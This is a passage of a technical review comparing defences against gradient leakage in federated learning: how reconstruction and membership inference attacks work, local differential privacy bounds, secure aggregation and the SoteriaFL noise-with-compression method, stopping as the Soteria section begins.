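# Defences against gradient leakage in federated learning: noise with compression, pruning and shuffling compared

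## What a client's update reveals and how attackers read it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, such as phone users or hospitals. A central server coordinates the training. The owners, called clients, train copies of the model on their own records and send back only an update, which is the resulting change to the model's parameters. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They proposed it for phones, whose photos and typed text are good training data but awkward to collect. They also expected it to improve privacy, because an update can never contain more information than the records used to compute it and will generally contain much less.

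An attacker can sometimes rebuild a training record exactly from an unprotected update (a reconstruction attack, or gradient inversion). An attacker can also try to tell whether a given record was in the training data (a membership inference attack, or MIA). In one family of defences, clients change what they send by adding noise, altering the training input, withholding part of the update, routing it through a party that hides the sender, or splitting it among several receivers. The value of such a defence depends on what the unprotected update would have revealed, and to whom.

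### One round of training

Take n clients, each with m records, and a model with d adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training runs for T rounds. At the start of round t the server sends the current parameters $w_t$ to the clients, or in large systems to a random fraction of them. In the simplest version each client i computes one gradient $g_i$ on its own records: for each of the d parameters, the rate at which the model's error (the loss) would change if that parameter rose a little. The client sends $g_i$, and the server averages what it receives and takes one step downhill, with a step size $\eta$ (the learning rate):

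$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

McMahan and colleagues call this FedSGD. Their main proposal, FedAvg, has each client take many such steps locally before it sends anything. With mini-batches of B records and E passes over its data, a client takes Em/B steps per round and then sends its new parameters, and the server subtracts $w_t$ from them. They designed FedAvg to save bandwidth, and in their experiments the extra local work cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. FedAvg without any defence is the usual baseline for accuracy and leakage.

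In both FedSGD and FedAvg, the client update is a list of d numbers. In FedSGD those numbers are the exact gradient at a model the server knows. In FedAvg they are $-\eta$ times a sum of gradients at a series of models, and the server knows only the first of these models.

### Who can read an update

Most published attacks assume an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but analyses everything it receives. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker may store and process each client's update separately. The attacker may not change the model's architecture or send out parameters that are not the real global model, so clients have no way of noticing the attack.

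A malicious server does alter the model. Geiping and colleagues consider reconstruction nearly trivial in that case, since the server could, for instance, put a fully connected layer at the front of the network, where the input can be recovered by division, as explained below. They also describe a subtler attack, in which the server swaps two rows of the final layer, which exchanges the meaning of two labels. A well-trained model makes small errors and so produces small gradients, and the swap makes the gradients large again. They thought a client would find this hard to detect. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a systematic review of these attacks, are more sceptical of malicious-server attacks in general. They consider inserted layers and large-scale parameter changes conspicuous, and think attacks that need them assume too much.

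*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also counts other clients and eavesdroppers as attackers. Another client normally receives only the global model each round, not individual updates. In systems without a server, participants exchange gradients directly with their neighbours, so any participant can attack, as Zhu, Liu and Han point out in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). An eavesdropper on an unencrypted link can read the updates sent over it, as the server can, but cannot interfere.

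Published attacks also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Du and colleagues rank these assumptions by how easily a real server could meet them. A server can most easily know the model, the gradient, the number of records and general facts about images. It is harder for the server to know the client's data distribution, local learning rate and batch size, or normalisation statistics (averages that some layers keep about their inputs), because clients need not disclose them.

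### Why a gradient contains the input

A fully connected layer takes an input vector x and computes, for each output i, a weighted sum plus a constant, the bias: $z_i = W_i \cdot x + b_i$. Suppose the client trained on a single record. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights in row i is the error signal at output i times the input, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal alone. So

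$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_i} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i}\, x$$

and both of these quantities are in the update. Take an input of (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and a bias gradient of −0.4. The three weight gradients are (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20). Anyone who receives those four numbers divides the last three by −0.4 and has (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) back, with no error and no guessing. Neither the label nor the current weights came into it. Without a bias the layer still leaks the input's direction, because the weight gradients are proportional to it, though the scale is lost.

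Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, pointed out that an honest-but-curious server could learn about local data in this setting. Geiping and colleagues later generalised this, proving that the gradients uniquely determine a network's input if the network begins with a run of fully connected layers, at least one of them has a bias, and none has an all-zero error signal. Image classifiers seldom begin with fully connected layers but often end with one, and dividing that layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients recovers the features that enter it. McMahan and colleagues had already described a cruder case in a 2016 footnote, where a model's input is a list of which words a user typed and the non-zero gradients show exactly which words those were.

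With two records in the batch, the update holds the average of their gradients, so the division returns a weighted mixture of the two inputs. For example, if a second record, (0.6, 0.1, 0.7), with a bias gradient of −0.1, joins the record above, the division returns (0.28, 0.74, 0.54), which is four parts of the first record to one of the second. If the two error signals have opposite signs, the result can fall outside the range of possible inputs. A malicious server can prevent the mixing by choosing weights so that each record in the batch activates a different row, and the division then recovers each record separately.

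Local steps can also interfere with reconstruction, but in a different way. For a single record and the network's first layer, plain gradient descent adds up multiples of the same x, so the sum is also a multiple of x and the division still works after any number of steps. This need not hold in deeper layers, whose inputs change as the layers beneath them are updated. With mini-batches, each step uses a different mix of records and computes its gradient at a model the server never received.

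### Matching gradients

Where division fails, an attacker can search. Zhu and colleagues turned reconstruction into an optimisation problem, and their attack, usually abbreviated DLG, is the ancestor of most later ones. The attacker has the model w and the observed gradient g, and looks for a made-up input x′ and label y′ whose gradient comes as close as possible to g:

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \; \lVert \nabla_w \ell(x', y'; w) - g \rVert^2$$

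The attacker starts with random noise as the guess, runs it through the model, computes its gradient and measures that gradient's distance from g. The attacker then adjusts the guess, not the model, to shrink the distance. In the running example, a first guess of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with the bias gradient held at −0.4 for simplicity, gives weight gradients of (−0.20, −0.20, −0.20). Their squared distance from the observed weight gradients is 0.04, and following its slope downward lowers the first entry of the guess, raises the second and leaves the third unchanged.

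On four image datasets, Zhu and colleagues recovered pictures with a mean squared error below 0.03, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method that relied on a generative model. With the language model BERT, they recovered sentences from a conference website almost word for word after 30 iterations. The conditions favoured the attacker. The networks had random, untrained weights, and Zhu and colleagues replaced the ReLU activation with a smoother one and removed strides from the convolutions because the search needs second derivatives. The attack worked for batches of up to eight records and images of up to 64 × 64 pixels.

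DLG often guessed the label wrong, which made its search for the input fail. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that an attacker can work out the label directly from the gradient. With the standard classification loss, the error signal at output i is the model's predicted probability for class i, minus one if i is the correct class, so only the correct class has a negative signal. If the layer in the running example is the output layer, the row with the −0.4 signal belongs to the true label, which means the model gave that label a probability of 0.6. This rule recovered every label on three datasets where DLG recovered between 79% and 90%, but it needs the gradient of a single record.

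Geiping and colleagues extended the attack to trained, deep networks. They compared the directions of the two gradients (their cosine similarity) instead of the distance between them, since a gradient's length mostly reflects how far training has progressed. They also changed the optimiser and added an image prior to favour plausible pictures. The prior was total variation, which penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. They scored reconstructions by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure, in decibels, of how small the average squared pixel error is. A higher PSNR means a better reconstruction and hence less privacy. The mixed quotient above, (0.28, 0.74, 0.54) against a true input of (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), would score about 19.5 dB.

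On a small untrained network the older method did far better, reaching 46 dB against the new method's 18 dB. On a trained ResNet (a standard deep image classifier) the older method reached 6.9 dB and the new one 14 dB. The total variation prior contributed little to this improvement. In an ablation, removing it lowered the result by 0.16 dB, while restoring the older distance measure lowered it by 5 dB and restoring the older optimiser by 15 dB. Geiping and colleagues also attacked an averaged gradient of 100 images. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a handful could be identified, so leakage from a batch can be very uneven.

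Later attackers have added stronger priors. Some match the normalisation statistics that clients may send with the update, and some search only among the images that a pre-trained generator can produce. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how this line of work extended to large batches, leakage that accumulates over several rounds, and text.

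### How far reconstruction reaches

Geiping and colleagues concluded that averaging over images or over local steps does not protect users. Du and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, calling the attacks "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Geiping and colleagues found that 100 local steps did not impede reconstruction of one image by an attack that simulates those steps. However, they used an untrained network and a learning rate of 0.0001, which barely changes the model, so the 100 gradients were probably nearly identical.

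Du and colleagues scored reconstructions with LPIPS, which compares two images by the responses they produce in a trained neural network. Identical images score 0, and a higher score means a worse reconstruction and more privacy. Du and colleagues treat anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. For batches of four small photographs, the score rose from 0.019 after one local step to 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. Knowing the client's batch size barely helped the attacker, with a score of 0.143 after ten mini-batches compared with 0.145 without that knowledge. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) found that records with the same label are hard to separate within a batch because their gradients are similar.

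Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, went further and gave the attacker the easiest batch size to attack, a single image, along with the correct label. Of the current image classifiers they attacked at the normal resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, only Swin-T yielded a partly recognisable picture. Three object detectors yielded nothing when clients trained normally.

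An attack might fail only because its optimiser is poor, so Valadi and colleagues also moved in a straight line from random noise to the true image and checked at each step whether the matching objective favoured the true direction over random steps of the same size. For one detector, the objective favoured the random step 97% of the time, which left an attacker no usable signal to follow. They attribute much of this to batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations by statistics of the current input. However, if clients send their running averages of these statistics, a server that has kept the previous round's values can subtract them out and recover the exact statistics of the client's batch.

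These negative results apply to images and an honest-but-curious server without a learned prior, not to the division attack or a server that tampers with the model. Other researchers are still extending the range of exact recovery. *SPEAR++* (2025) borrows methods from dictionary learning (the search for a few hidden building blocks behind many observations) to handle larger batches. It describes the conditions for a realistic threat as poorly understood.

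That uncertainty affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that such attacks could expose, and the project was not extended.

### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to learn only whether a given record was in the training data. This is much less than a reconstructed image would reveal, but it can still be damaging. If a hospital trained a cancer model only on its cancer patients, learning that someone's record was used reveals that person's cancer diagnosis.

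Membership inference works because a model usually fits the records it trained on better than new ones. The simplest version computes the model's loss on a record and classifies the record as a member if the loss is below a threshold. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 for one record and 0.3 for another, the losses are −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 and −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20. With a threshold of 0.8, the attack would classify only the first record as a member. To choose a threshold, or to train a classifier that replaces it, an attacker can build shadow models, which imitate the target and are trained on similar data. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on.

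Federated learning gives this attacker more information than a finished model would. Bai and colleagues divide the attacks into those that use the exchanged updates and those that use the trend of the model's outputs over the rounds. A server can compute the gradient of a suspected record and check whether a client's update points in the same direction. A curious client can't see other clients' updates, but it can watch the global model's loss on the record fall from round to round.

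Two scores are common for membership inference attacks (MIAs). MIA accuracy is the share of correct answers, usually on a test set of half members and half non-members, so random guessing scores 0.5. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is the share of members the attacker finds when the threshold is so strict that the attacker wrongly flags only, say, 0.1% of non-members. This second score reveals attacks that classify a few people with high confidence but only guess about the rest, which accuracy can miss.

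### Local differential privacy

All the results so far concern particular attacks, and a better attack can overturn them. Local differential privacy (LDP) is a guarantee against every attack, including those nobody has thought of. Let M be the randomised procedure by which a client turns its data into a message. M satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-LDP if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible messages,

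$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small epsilon means that swapping one record barely changes what the client is likely to send. Delta, normally tiny, allows for rare exceptions. Because the client randomises its own message, it doesn't need to trust the server. The guarantee has to cover all the messages a client sends over T rounds, and it weakens with each round.

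For membership inference, let S be the set of messages that lead an attacker to answer "member". The formula then limits the true-positive rate to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, negligible $\delta$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attacker can find more than about 0.27% of the members. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the bound is almost 300%, so it no longer limits the attacker, though actual attacks may still do badly.

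A plain gradient does not satisfy this guarantee for any finite epsilon. The client in the running example sends the same four numbers, including −0.4, every time, and a client with a different record would almost never send them.

### Secure aggregation

Cryptography is another defence. In secure aggregation, clients encrypt or mask their updates so that the server learns only the sum. Additively homomorphic encryption, which Phong and colleagues used in their system, lets the server add up ciphertexts it cannot read. The sum is unchanged, so accuracy hardly drops. Zhu and colleagues considered cryptography the most secure of the options they reviewed, but noted that secure aggregation requires gradients in integer form and that homomorphic encryption protects against the server only. Du and colleagues add that cryptography requires more computation and communication.

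Hiding individual updates does not reduce what their sum, or the finished model, reveals about a training record. Noise, pruning and input perturbation change the numbers the client sends. The server can still read each message, and the client relies on it revealing less than the true update would. Shuffling and splitting also leave the numbers readable, but shuffling hides which client sent an update, and splitting prevents any one receiver from getting all of it.

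## Noise and shifted compression: SoteriaFL

A client can give its records a local differential privacy guarantee by adding random noise to its update before sending it. The noisy update is as long as the original, so a phone on a slow connection may have to upload millions of numbers every round. Compressing the update saves bandwidth but introduces further error. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) combined noise and compression in *SoteriaFL* and proved guarantees for its privacy, accuracy and bandwidth use. SoteriaFL is unrelated to Soteria (2021), a defence that perturbs a single layer of the model.

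SoteriaFL clients add noise before compressing. Compressing first would require specially designed noise, because ordinary noise would turn a short, coarse message back into a long, finely graded one.

### One round of SoteriaFL

Every client takes part in every round and sends one noisy gradient, so SoteriaFL builds on FedSGD and leaves out FedAvg's local steps. Each client also stores a reference $s_i$, a list of d numbers that starts at zero and gradually comes to resemble the client's own gradient. In round t, client i does the following:

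1. It draws B of its m records at random and computes each record's gradient at the current model $w_t$.
2. It clips each of these gradients: if one is longer than a fixed limit G, the client shrinks the whole vector to length G. It then averages them into $\tilde g_i^t$.
3. It adds independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each of the d entries, which gives $g_i^t = \tilde g_i^t + \xi_i^t$.
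4. It subtracts its reference, leaving $g_i^t - s_i^t$.
5. It compresses this difference and sends the result, $v_i^t = \mathcal{C}(g_i^t - s_i^t)$, to the server.
6. It moves its reference towards the noisy gradient: $s_i^{t+1} = s_i^t + \gamma v_i^t$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed step size.

The server keeps $s^t$, the average of all the clients' references. It adds this to the average of the messages, updates the model and then updates its reference in the same way as the clients:

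$$\bar v^t = s^t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i^t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\bar v^t, \qquad s^{t+1} = s^t + \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i^t$$

The published SoteriaFL algorithm does not clip gradients. Its proofs assume that no record's gradient has a norm above G, but Li and colleagues clip in their experiments because a usable bound is hard to find for neural networks. Real clients would have to clip, because a malicious server could otherwise send them a model that produces gradients too large for the noise to give the promised privacy.

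The compression operator $\mathcal{C}$ can be any random map that is correct on average and whose error stays in proportion to its input:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{C}(x)] = x, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathcal{C}(x) - x\rVert^2 \le \omega \lVert x \rVert^2$$

With no compression, omega is 0. In random sparsification, the standard example of compression, the client picks k of the d entries at random, multiplies them by d/k to make up for the missing ones, and sends only those. This gives an omega of d/k − 1.

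The record from the earlier example had the input (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and the gradient (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20, −0.40), where the last entry is the bias gradient. This gradient has length 0.58, so clipping at G = 0.5 multiplies all four entries by 0.86 and gives (−0.069, −0.311, −0.173, −0.345). Dividing the first three entries by the fourth still returns (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), because clipping scales every entry by the same factor. Clipping limits how far one record can pull the average, but on its own it hides only the length of this record's gradient.

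Now the client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the four draws are 0.10, −0.15, 0.05 and 0.20. The noisy gradient is (0.031, −0.461, −0.123, −0.145), and the division returns (−0.21, 3.18, 0.84), which no longer matches the input (0.2, 0.9, 0.5). But an attacker who knows that inputs lie between 0 and 1 would round this to (0, 1, 0.84), which is still a fair guess, so such weak noise protects little. If the client held only this record and sent only one message, the textbook formula for Gaussian noise would require a standard deviation of about 3.8 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.001$. That is eleven times the largest entry of the original gradient, and the quotients would be almost pure noise.

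With the weaker noise, if the client sends two of its four entries, omega is 1. The reference starts at zero, so in the first round the client compresses the whole noisy gradient. If it picks the second and fourth entries, it doubles them and sends (0, −0.92, 0, −0.29). Li and colleagues' formula gives $\gamma$ = 0.43, so the reference becomes (0, −0.40, 0, −0.13). If the next noisy gradient were the same, the client would only have to compress its difference from the reference, (0.03, −0.06, −0.12, −0.02). The squared length of this difference is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the vector compressed in the first round, and the compression error shrinks in proportion.

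### How much noise the guarantee needs

SoteriaFL satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-LDP over all T rounds if each client uses noise with variance

$$\sigma^2 = c\,\frac{G^2\, T \log(1/\delta)}{m^2 \varepsilon^2}$$

where c is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. Replacing one record moves the average gradient of a client's m records by at most 2G/m, so the standard deviation has to scale with G/m. The factor T is there because the server sees a new noisy gradient every round. When the model barely changes between rounds, the server could average T of these gradients and cut the noise variance T-fold, and the extra noise cancels that gain. Doubling the number of rounds therefore doubles the variance, halving epsilon quadruples it, and doubling the number of records per client divides it by four.

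The batch size $B$ does not appear in the formula because a smaller batch gives each record more weight but makes it less likely to be sampled. These two effects offset each other as long as $\varepsilon$ stays below a constant times $B^2T/m^2$.

Li and colleagues measure accuracy by the squared length of the gradient of the overall loss f, averaged over the rounds. It is zero where training has nothing left to improve locally, which for a neural network need not be the best model. With enough clients, SoteriaFL guarantees

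$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f(w_t)\rVert^2 \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{G\sqrt{(1+\omega)\,L\,d\,\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}\; m\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

where L measures how quickly gradients can change as the parameters move. More records, more clients or a larger epsilon tighten the bound, and more parameters loosen it: a model 100 times as large has a bound ten times as loose. If the clients trusted the server to add the noise to the sum, the bound would have n in the denominator instead of $\sqrt{n}$. So distrust of the server costs a factor of about 3 with 10 clients and about 89 with 8,000. Shuffling the noisy messages can win some of this back.

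### Why the reference saves rounds

Li and colleagues first analysed a simpler method, CDP-SGD, in which clients compress the noisy gradient directly and nobody keeps a reference. CDP-SGD needs the same noise for the same guarantee and reaches the same accuracy bound. The difference is in the number of rounds:

$$T_{\text{CDP-SGD}} = O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{nL}\; m\,\varepsilon}{G\sqrt{(1+\omega)\,d\log(1/\delta)}} + \frac{m^2\varepsilon^2}{d\log(1/\delta)}\right)$$

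With enough clients, SoteriaFL's number of rounds has only the term proportional to m, so it doubles if every client's dataset doubles. CDP-SGD also has an $m^2$ term, and its number of rounds roughly quadruples once that term dominates. The $m^2$ term has d in its denominator, so it matters most when clients hold many records and the model is small.

The $m^2$ comes from differences between the clients' gradients. Suppose the model is fully trained, and two clients have gradients of +1 and −1 in one entry. The average is 0, so the model should not move. If each client sends a random 5% of its entries and multiplies them by 20, the server usually receives nothing for this entry but occasionally gets +20 or −20, and the model keeps jumping. Smaller steps average out the jumps, but training then needs more steps. In the proof, the compression error's contribution to the final bound falls as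 1/T, while the privacy noise's contribution does not depend on T. The compression error is as small as the noise only when T is on the order of $m^2$. Using each client's full local gradient does not help, because the compression error remains.

With a reference, the client whose gradient is +1 has a reference close to +1 and compresses a difference close to 0, so the jumps shrink towards 0. When each client sends 5% of its entries, the expected squared gap between its reference and its true gradient shrinks by 2.5% per round, apart from what the model's movement and the fresh noise add. The fresh noise can't be predicted, so a reference can't remove it. Compression therefore still multiplies the noise variance by 1 + omega, which is why omega stays in the accuracy bound.

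### Sending 5% of the update

When clients send one entry in 20, $\omega$ is 19, and the factor $\sqrt{1+\omega}$ makes the accuracy bound about 4.5 times as loose as it would be without compression. Li and colleagues describe their method as sacrificing no utility, which holds only if $\omega$ is treated as a constant and ignored.

The bounds above also assume $n \ge (1+\omega)^3$, which means 8,000 clients for $\omega = 19$. Li and colleagues call this condition typical of federated learning. It may hold for a phone keyboard, but ten hospitals could meet it only by sending at least 46% of the entries. With fewer clients, the accuracy guarantee weakens as $\tau = (1+\omega)^{3/2}/\sqrt{n}$ grows. For ten clients sending 5% of the entries, $\tau$ is 28, and the accuracy bound and number of rounds for the basic version of SoteriaFL are both about six times as large. Privacy does not depend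 on this condition, since the noise formula contains neither $n$ nor $\omega$.

The experiments used this setting, with 10 clients each sending 5% of the entries. Li and colleagues trained two models with $\delta = 10^{-3}$. One was a logistic regression with an added penalty, trained on a9a, a standard dataset for two-way classification, with epsilon at 1, 5 and 10. The other was a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units and about 51,000 parameters, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with epsilon at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. They compared CDP-SGD, two versions of SoteriaFL and two private methods without compression, and tuned the learning rate for each method.

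The uncompressed methods converged faster per round, but the compressed methods converged faster per bit sent, as expected when 20 compressed rounds send as many bits as one uncompressed round. SoteriaFL usually beat CDP-SGD, even though the experiments used only ten clients, far too few for the theory to guarantee that result.

SoteriaFL-SVRG did less well. It reduces sampling error by correcting each mini-batch gradient with a full local gradient from an earlier model. On a9a it was slightly better than the basic version, but on MNIST it could be worse than CDP-SGD. This may be because the correction puts more information about each record into the message, so the privacy theorem requires eight times the noise variance.

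Li and colleagues reported training loss, test accuracy, gradient norms and bits sent. They ran no reconstruction or membership inference attacks, so their only evidence of privacy is the theorem. Others later tested attacks on SoteriaFL, PriPrune and Shatter.

### What protects and what saves bandwidth

The privacy proof treats compression as post-processing. Once a client has added its noise, further processing of the noisy gradient cannot reveal more about a record unless it uses the data again. Random compression does not use the data, so the guarantee still holds. However, compression does not reduce the noise the theorem requires, so a client that sends 5% of its entries has to add as much noise as one that sends them all.

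The reference hides nothing from the server either, because it starts at zero and changes only by $\gamma v_i^t$, and the server receives every $v_i^t$. The server needs only the average reference to run the protocol, but an honest-but-curious server that logs the messages can compute each client's reference exactly. Li and colleagues' proof therefore treats the reference as known to the server.

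The logged references come close to the noisy gradients. At omega = 19, $\gamma$ is 0.049 and compression multiplies each transmitted entry by 20, so each time a client sends an entry, the reference moves 99% of the way to the current noisy value. The server has received 64% of a client's entries at least once after 20 rounds, and 95% after 60. These values come from different rounds, but if the model is changing slowly, together they form nearly a whole noisy gradient. Compression delays the attacker, but without the noise the server would end up with something close to the plain gradient.

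In *ERIS*, Fenoglio, Polverino and colleagues (2026) describe a federated system that splits each update among several receivers and can optionally use shifted compression without noise. They write that this compression "does not, by itself, guarantee privacy". Their protection depends on each receiver seeing only a small part of each update.

### What epsilon promises against membership inference

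The bound on true positives given earlier also limits an attacker's accuracy. If half of the candidate records are members and $\delta = 0$, any attacker errs with probability at least $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, so accuracy is at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (Guo, Karrer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of epsilon at 0.1, where accuracy cannot exceed about 53%. At epsilon 1 the limit is 73%. At epsilon 2, which Guo and colleagues describe as roughly the least that private training on MNIST needed for reasonable model accuracy, it is 88%. At epsilon 10 it is over 99.99%, so the bound gives practically no protection.

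Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) write in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* that a guarantee needs an epsilon of about 1 and a delta of at most one over the number of records to be meaningful against membership inference. If the ten clients in the SoteriaFL experiments shared MNIST's 60,000 training images equally, each held 6,000, and a delta of 1/1,000 was six times this limit. A client that published each of its records with probability 1/1,000 would satisfy the guarantee even with epsilon at 0, while exposing six records on average.

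These are limits on the best possible attack against the worst-placed record.

### What epsilon promises against reconstruction

Reconstruction is harder than membership inference because the attacker must learn many bits about a record instead of one. A value of epsilon too large to prevent membership inference may therefore still prevent reconstruction. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) formalises this with a deliberately strong attacker, who knows the training algorithm and every training record except one. A defence that stops this attacker also stops weaker ones.

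The limit depends on how well the attacker could guess without the model. Let $\kappa$ be the chance that the best blind guess comes close enough to the missing record to count as a success. Under $\varepsilon$-differential privacy with $\delta = 0$, seeing the client's messages can raise that chance to at most

$$\kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}$$

Take a secret that is equally likely to be any of a million values, such as a six-digit code. Then $\kappa$ is one in a million. For the values of epsilon in the SoteriaFL experiments, the two limits are:

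| Epsilon | Membership inference accuracy, at most | Chance of recovering the code, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.0007% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.015% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2% |
| 16 | 99.99999% | no limit |

The delta of 0.001 in those experiments would add as much as 0.1 percentage points to each figure, which for the code is far more than the limit at small epsilon. The code is also a favourable case for the defence. If the secret is a yes-or-no diagnosis, $\kappa$ is one half and the formula gives no guarantee even at epsilon 1. An attacker who has narrowed a photograph down to ten candidates is in nearly as strong a position.

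When a record contains many hard-to-guess values, the chance of guessing it blind falls exponentially with the number of values. Balle and colleagues show that a large epsilon can then still prevent reconstruction, as long as epsilon grows more slowly than the number of values. Their attack trained a neural network to reconstruct the missing image from a model's parameters. It worked on models without privacy protection but failed on models trained with a much larger epsilon than is needed to stop membership inference.

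That attacker saw only the finished model, whereas a federated server sees an update in every round. Hayes and colleagues gave the attacker all the noisy gradients from DP-SGD, the standard private training method, which clips each record's gradient and adds noise as SoteriaFL does. They subtracted the gradients of the known records and searched for an image whose gradients matched the remainder across all rounds. At large epsilon, this attack was orders of magnitude better than the attack on the finished model. But it began to work well only at an epsilon between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

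The attack used almost no knowledge of what images look like, so those numbers may not hold for a server with a good image prior. Hayes and colleagues later derived a tighter limit on the success of an attacker who picks the true record from a list of candidates, along with an attack that nearly reaches it. They also found that reconstruction success can vary a lot between training runs with the same epsilon and delta but different noise and sampling settings, so epsilon alone is an unreliable guide to this risk.

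Other bounds concern the size of the attacker's error instead of the chance of success. For values between 0 and M, Guo and colleagues proved that the attacker's mean squared error is at least $M^2/(4(e^{\varepsilon}-1))$. For ages from 0 to 100 and an epsilon of 2, the bound is 391, a typical error of almost 20 years, even though membership inference at this epsilon could be 88% accurate.

This simple form of the bound covers only unbiased attackers, whose guesses are right on average whatever the true value is. Real attackers have expectations that bias their guesses. At epsilon 1 the bound on mean squared error is 1,455, but if ages are spread evenly, an attacker who always guesses 50 has an error of only 833 without looking at any update.

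Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, make the same objection about images. Guo and colleagues set the threshold for "perfect privacy" at a mean squared error of 1 for pixels between 0 and 1, but guessing mid-grey for every pixel gives an error of 0.25 or less.

Their own bound also covers biased attackers. They calculate the maximum number of bits DP-SGD can reveal about one record, which depends only on the noise and the sampling rate, and estimate from sample images how unpredictable such records are. They turn these two figures into a minimum error using rate-distortion theory, which describes how accurately a limited number of bits can represent something. They assume the attacker sees every noisy update and knows all the other training records and the distribution the images come from.

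Bourne and Allison express the minimum error as a fraction of the error from guessing the average image, which is the best guess without any access to training. A fraction of 1 means the updates were useless to the attacker. At epsilon 8, the fraction was at least 0.68 to 0.75 on four image datasets, and their method would give only about 0.9 even if training revealed nothing. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the fraction was still 0.51 at epsilon 16, and the model was 96.1% accurate, one percentage point below a model without privacy.

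The error bound should carry over to SoteriaFL, since a client's noisy gradients are the same as those from DP-SGD on its own records, and compression cannot add information. The accuracy may not carry over, because Bourne and Allison trained on one large central dataset, while a SoteriaFL client with a few hundred records would need far more noise for the same epsilon.

Their guarantee also holds on average over people, and in their experiments some individual images fell below the bound. These exceptions are not random. Guo and colleagues estimated the leakage of each training image separately and found that, on CIFAR-10, the images that leaked least were typical of their class, while those that leaked most were hard even for a human to classify. In a medical dataset, patients with unusual conditions would presumably be the most exposed.

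### One record or a whole client

SoteriaFL guarantees privacy for a single record and adds just enough noise to hide a change in that record. If a hospital holds ten scans of the same patient, the guarantee for all ten together has an epsilon roughly ten times as large and a larger delta. On a phone, where all the records belong to one person, the guarantee covers each typed sentence but not the person's habits across thousands of sentences.

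Client-level differential privacy would cover them, because it compares datasets that differ in everything one client holds. *First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL* (2025) adopts this stronger definition. It draws on error feedback, in which clients track what compression discarded and correct for it later, a technique related to SoteriaFL's reference. Several recent methods use the same idea to correct for clipping instead.

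*Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism* (2026) proposes another scheme that combines noise with compression, saving bandwidth with adjustable privacy, and analyses its convergence. *Strategies for Improving Communication Efficiency in Distributed and Federated Learning* (2025) uses SoteriaFL's privacy theorem to set the noise for a method called LDP-FedP3, so that method's guarantee also relies on the per-record definition of privacy.

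## Changing the training input or one layer: Soteria, data transformation and input mixing

Adding noise to every entry of a client's update protects privacy but lowers accuracy. In 2020 and 2021 several groups tried to avoid most of this loss by changing only the part of the computation that reveals images. With Soteria, clients withhold some of one layer's gradient. Automatic transformation search alters the training images, InstaHide blends them with other images, and PRECODE adds a random layer to the model. In their designers' tests, all four stopped known attacks with little loss of accuracy. But none of them has a differential privacy guarantee, and other researchers published an attack on each one within a year of its proposal.

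### Soteria

Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective*, traced the leak to the fully connected layers. They named their defence Soteria in the 2021 conference version. Unlike SoteriaFL, Soteria adds no random noise to the update and has no differential privacy parameter (epsilon).

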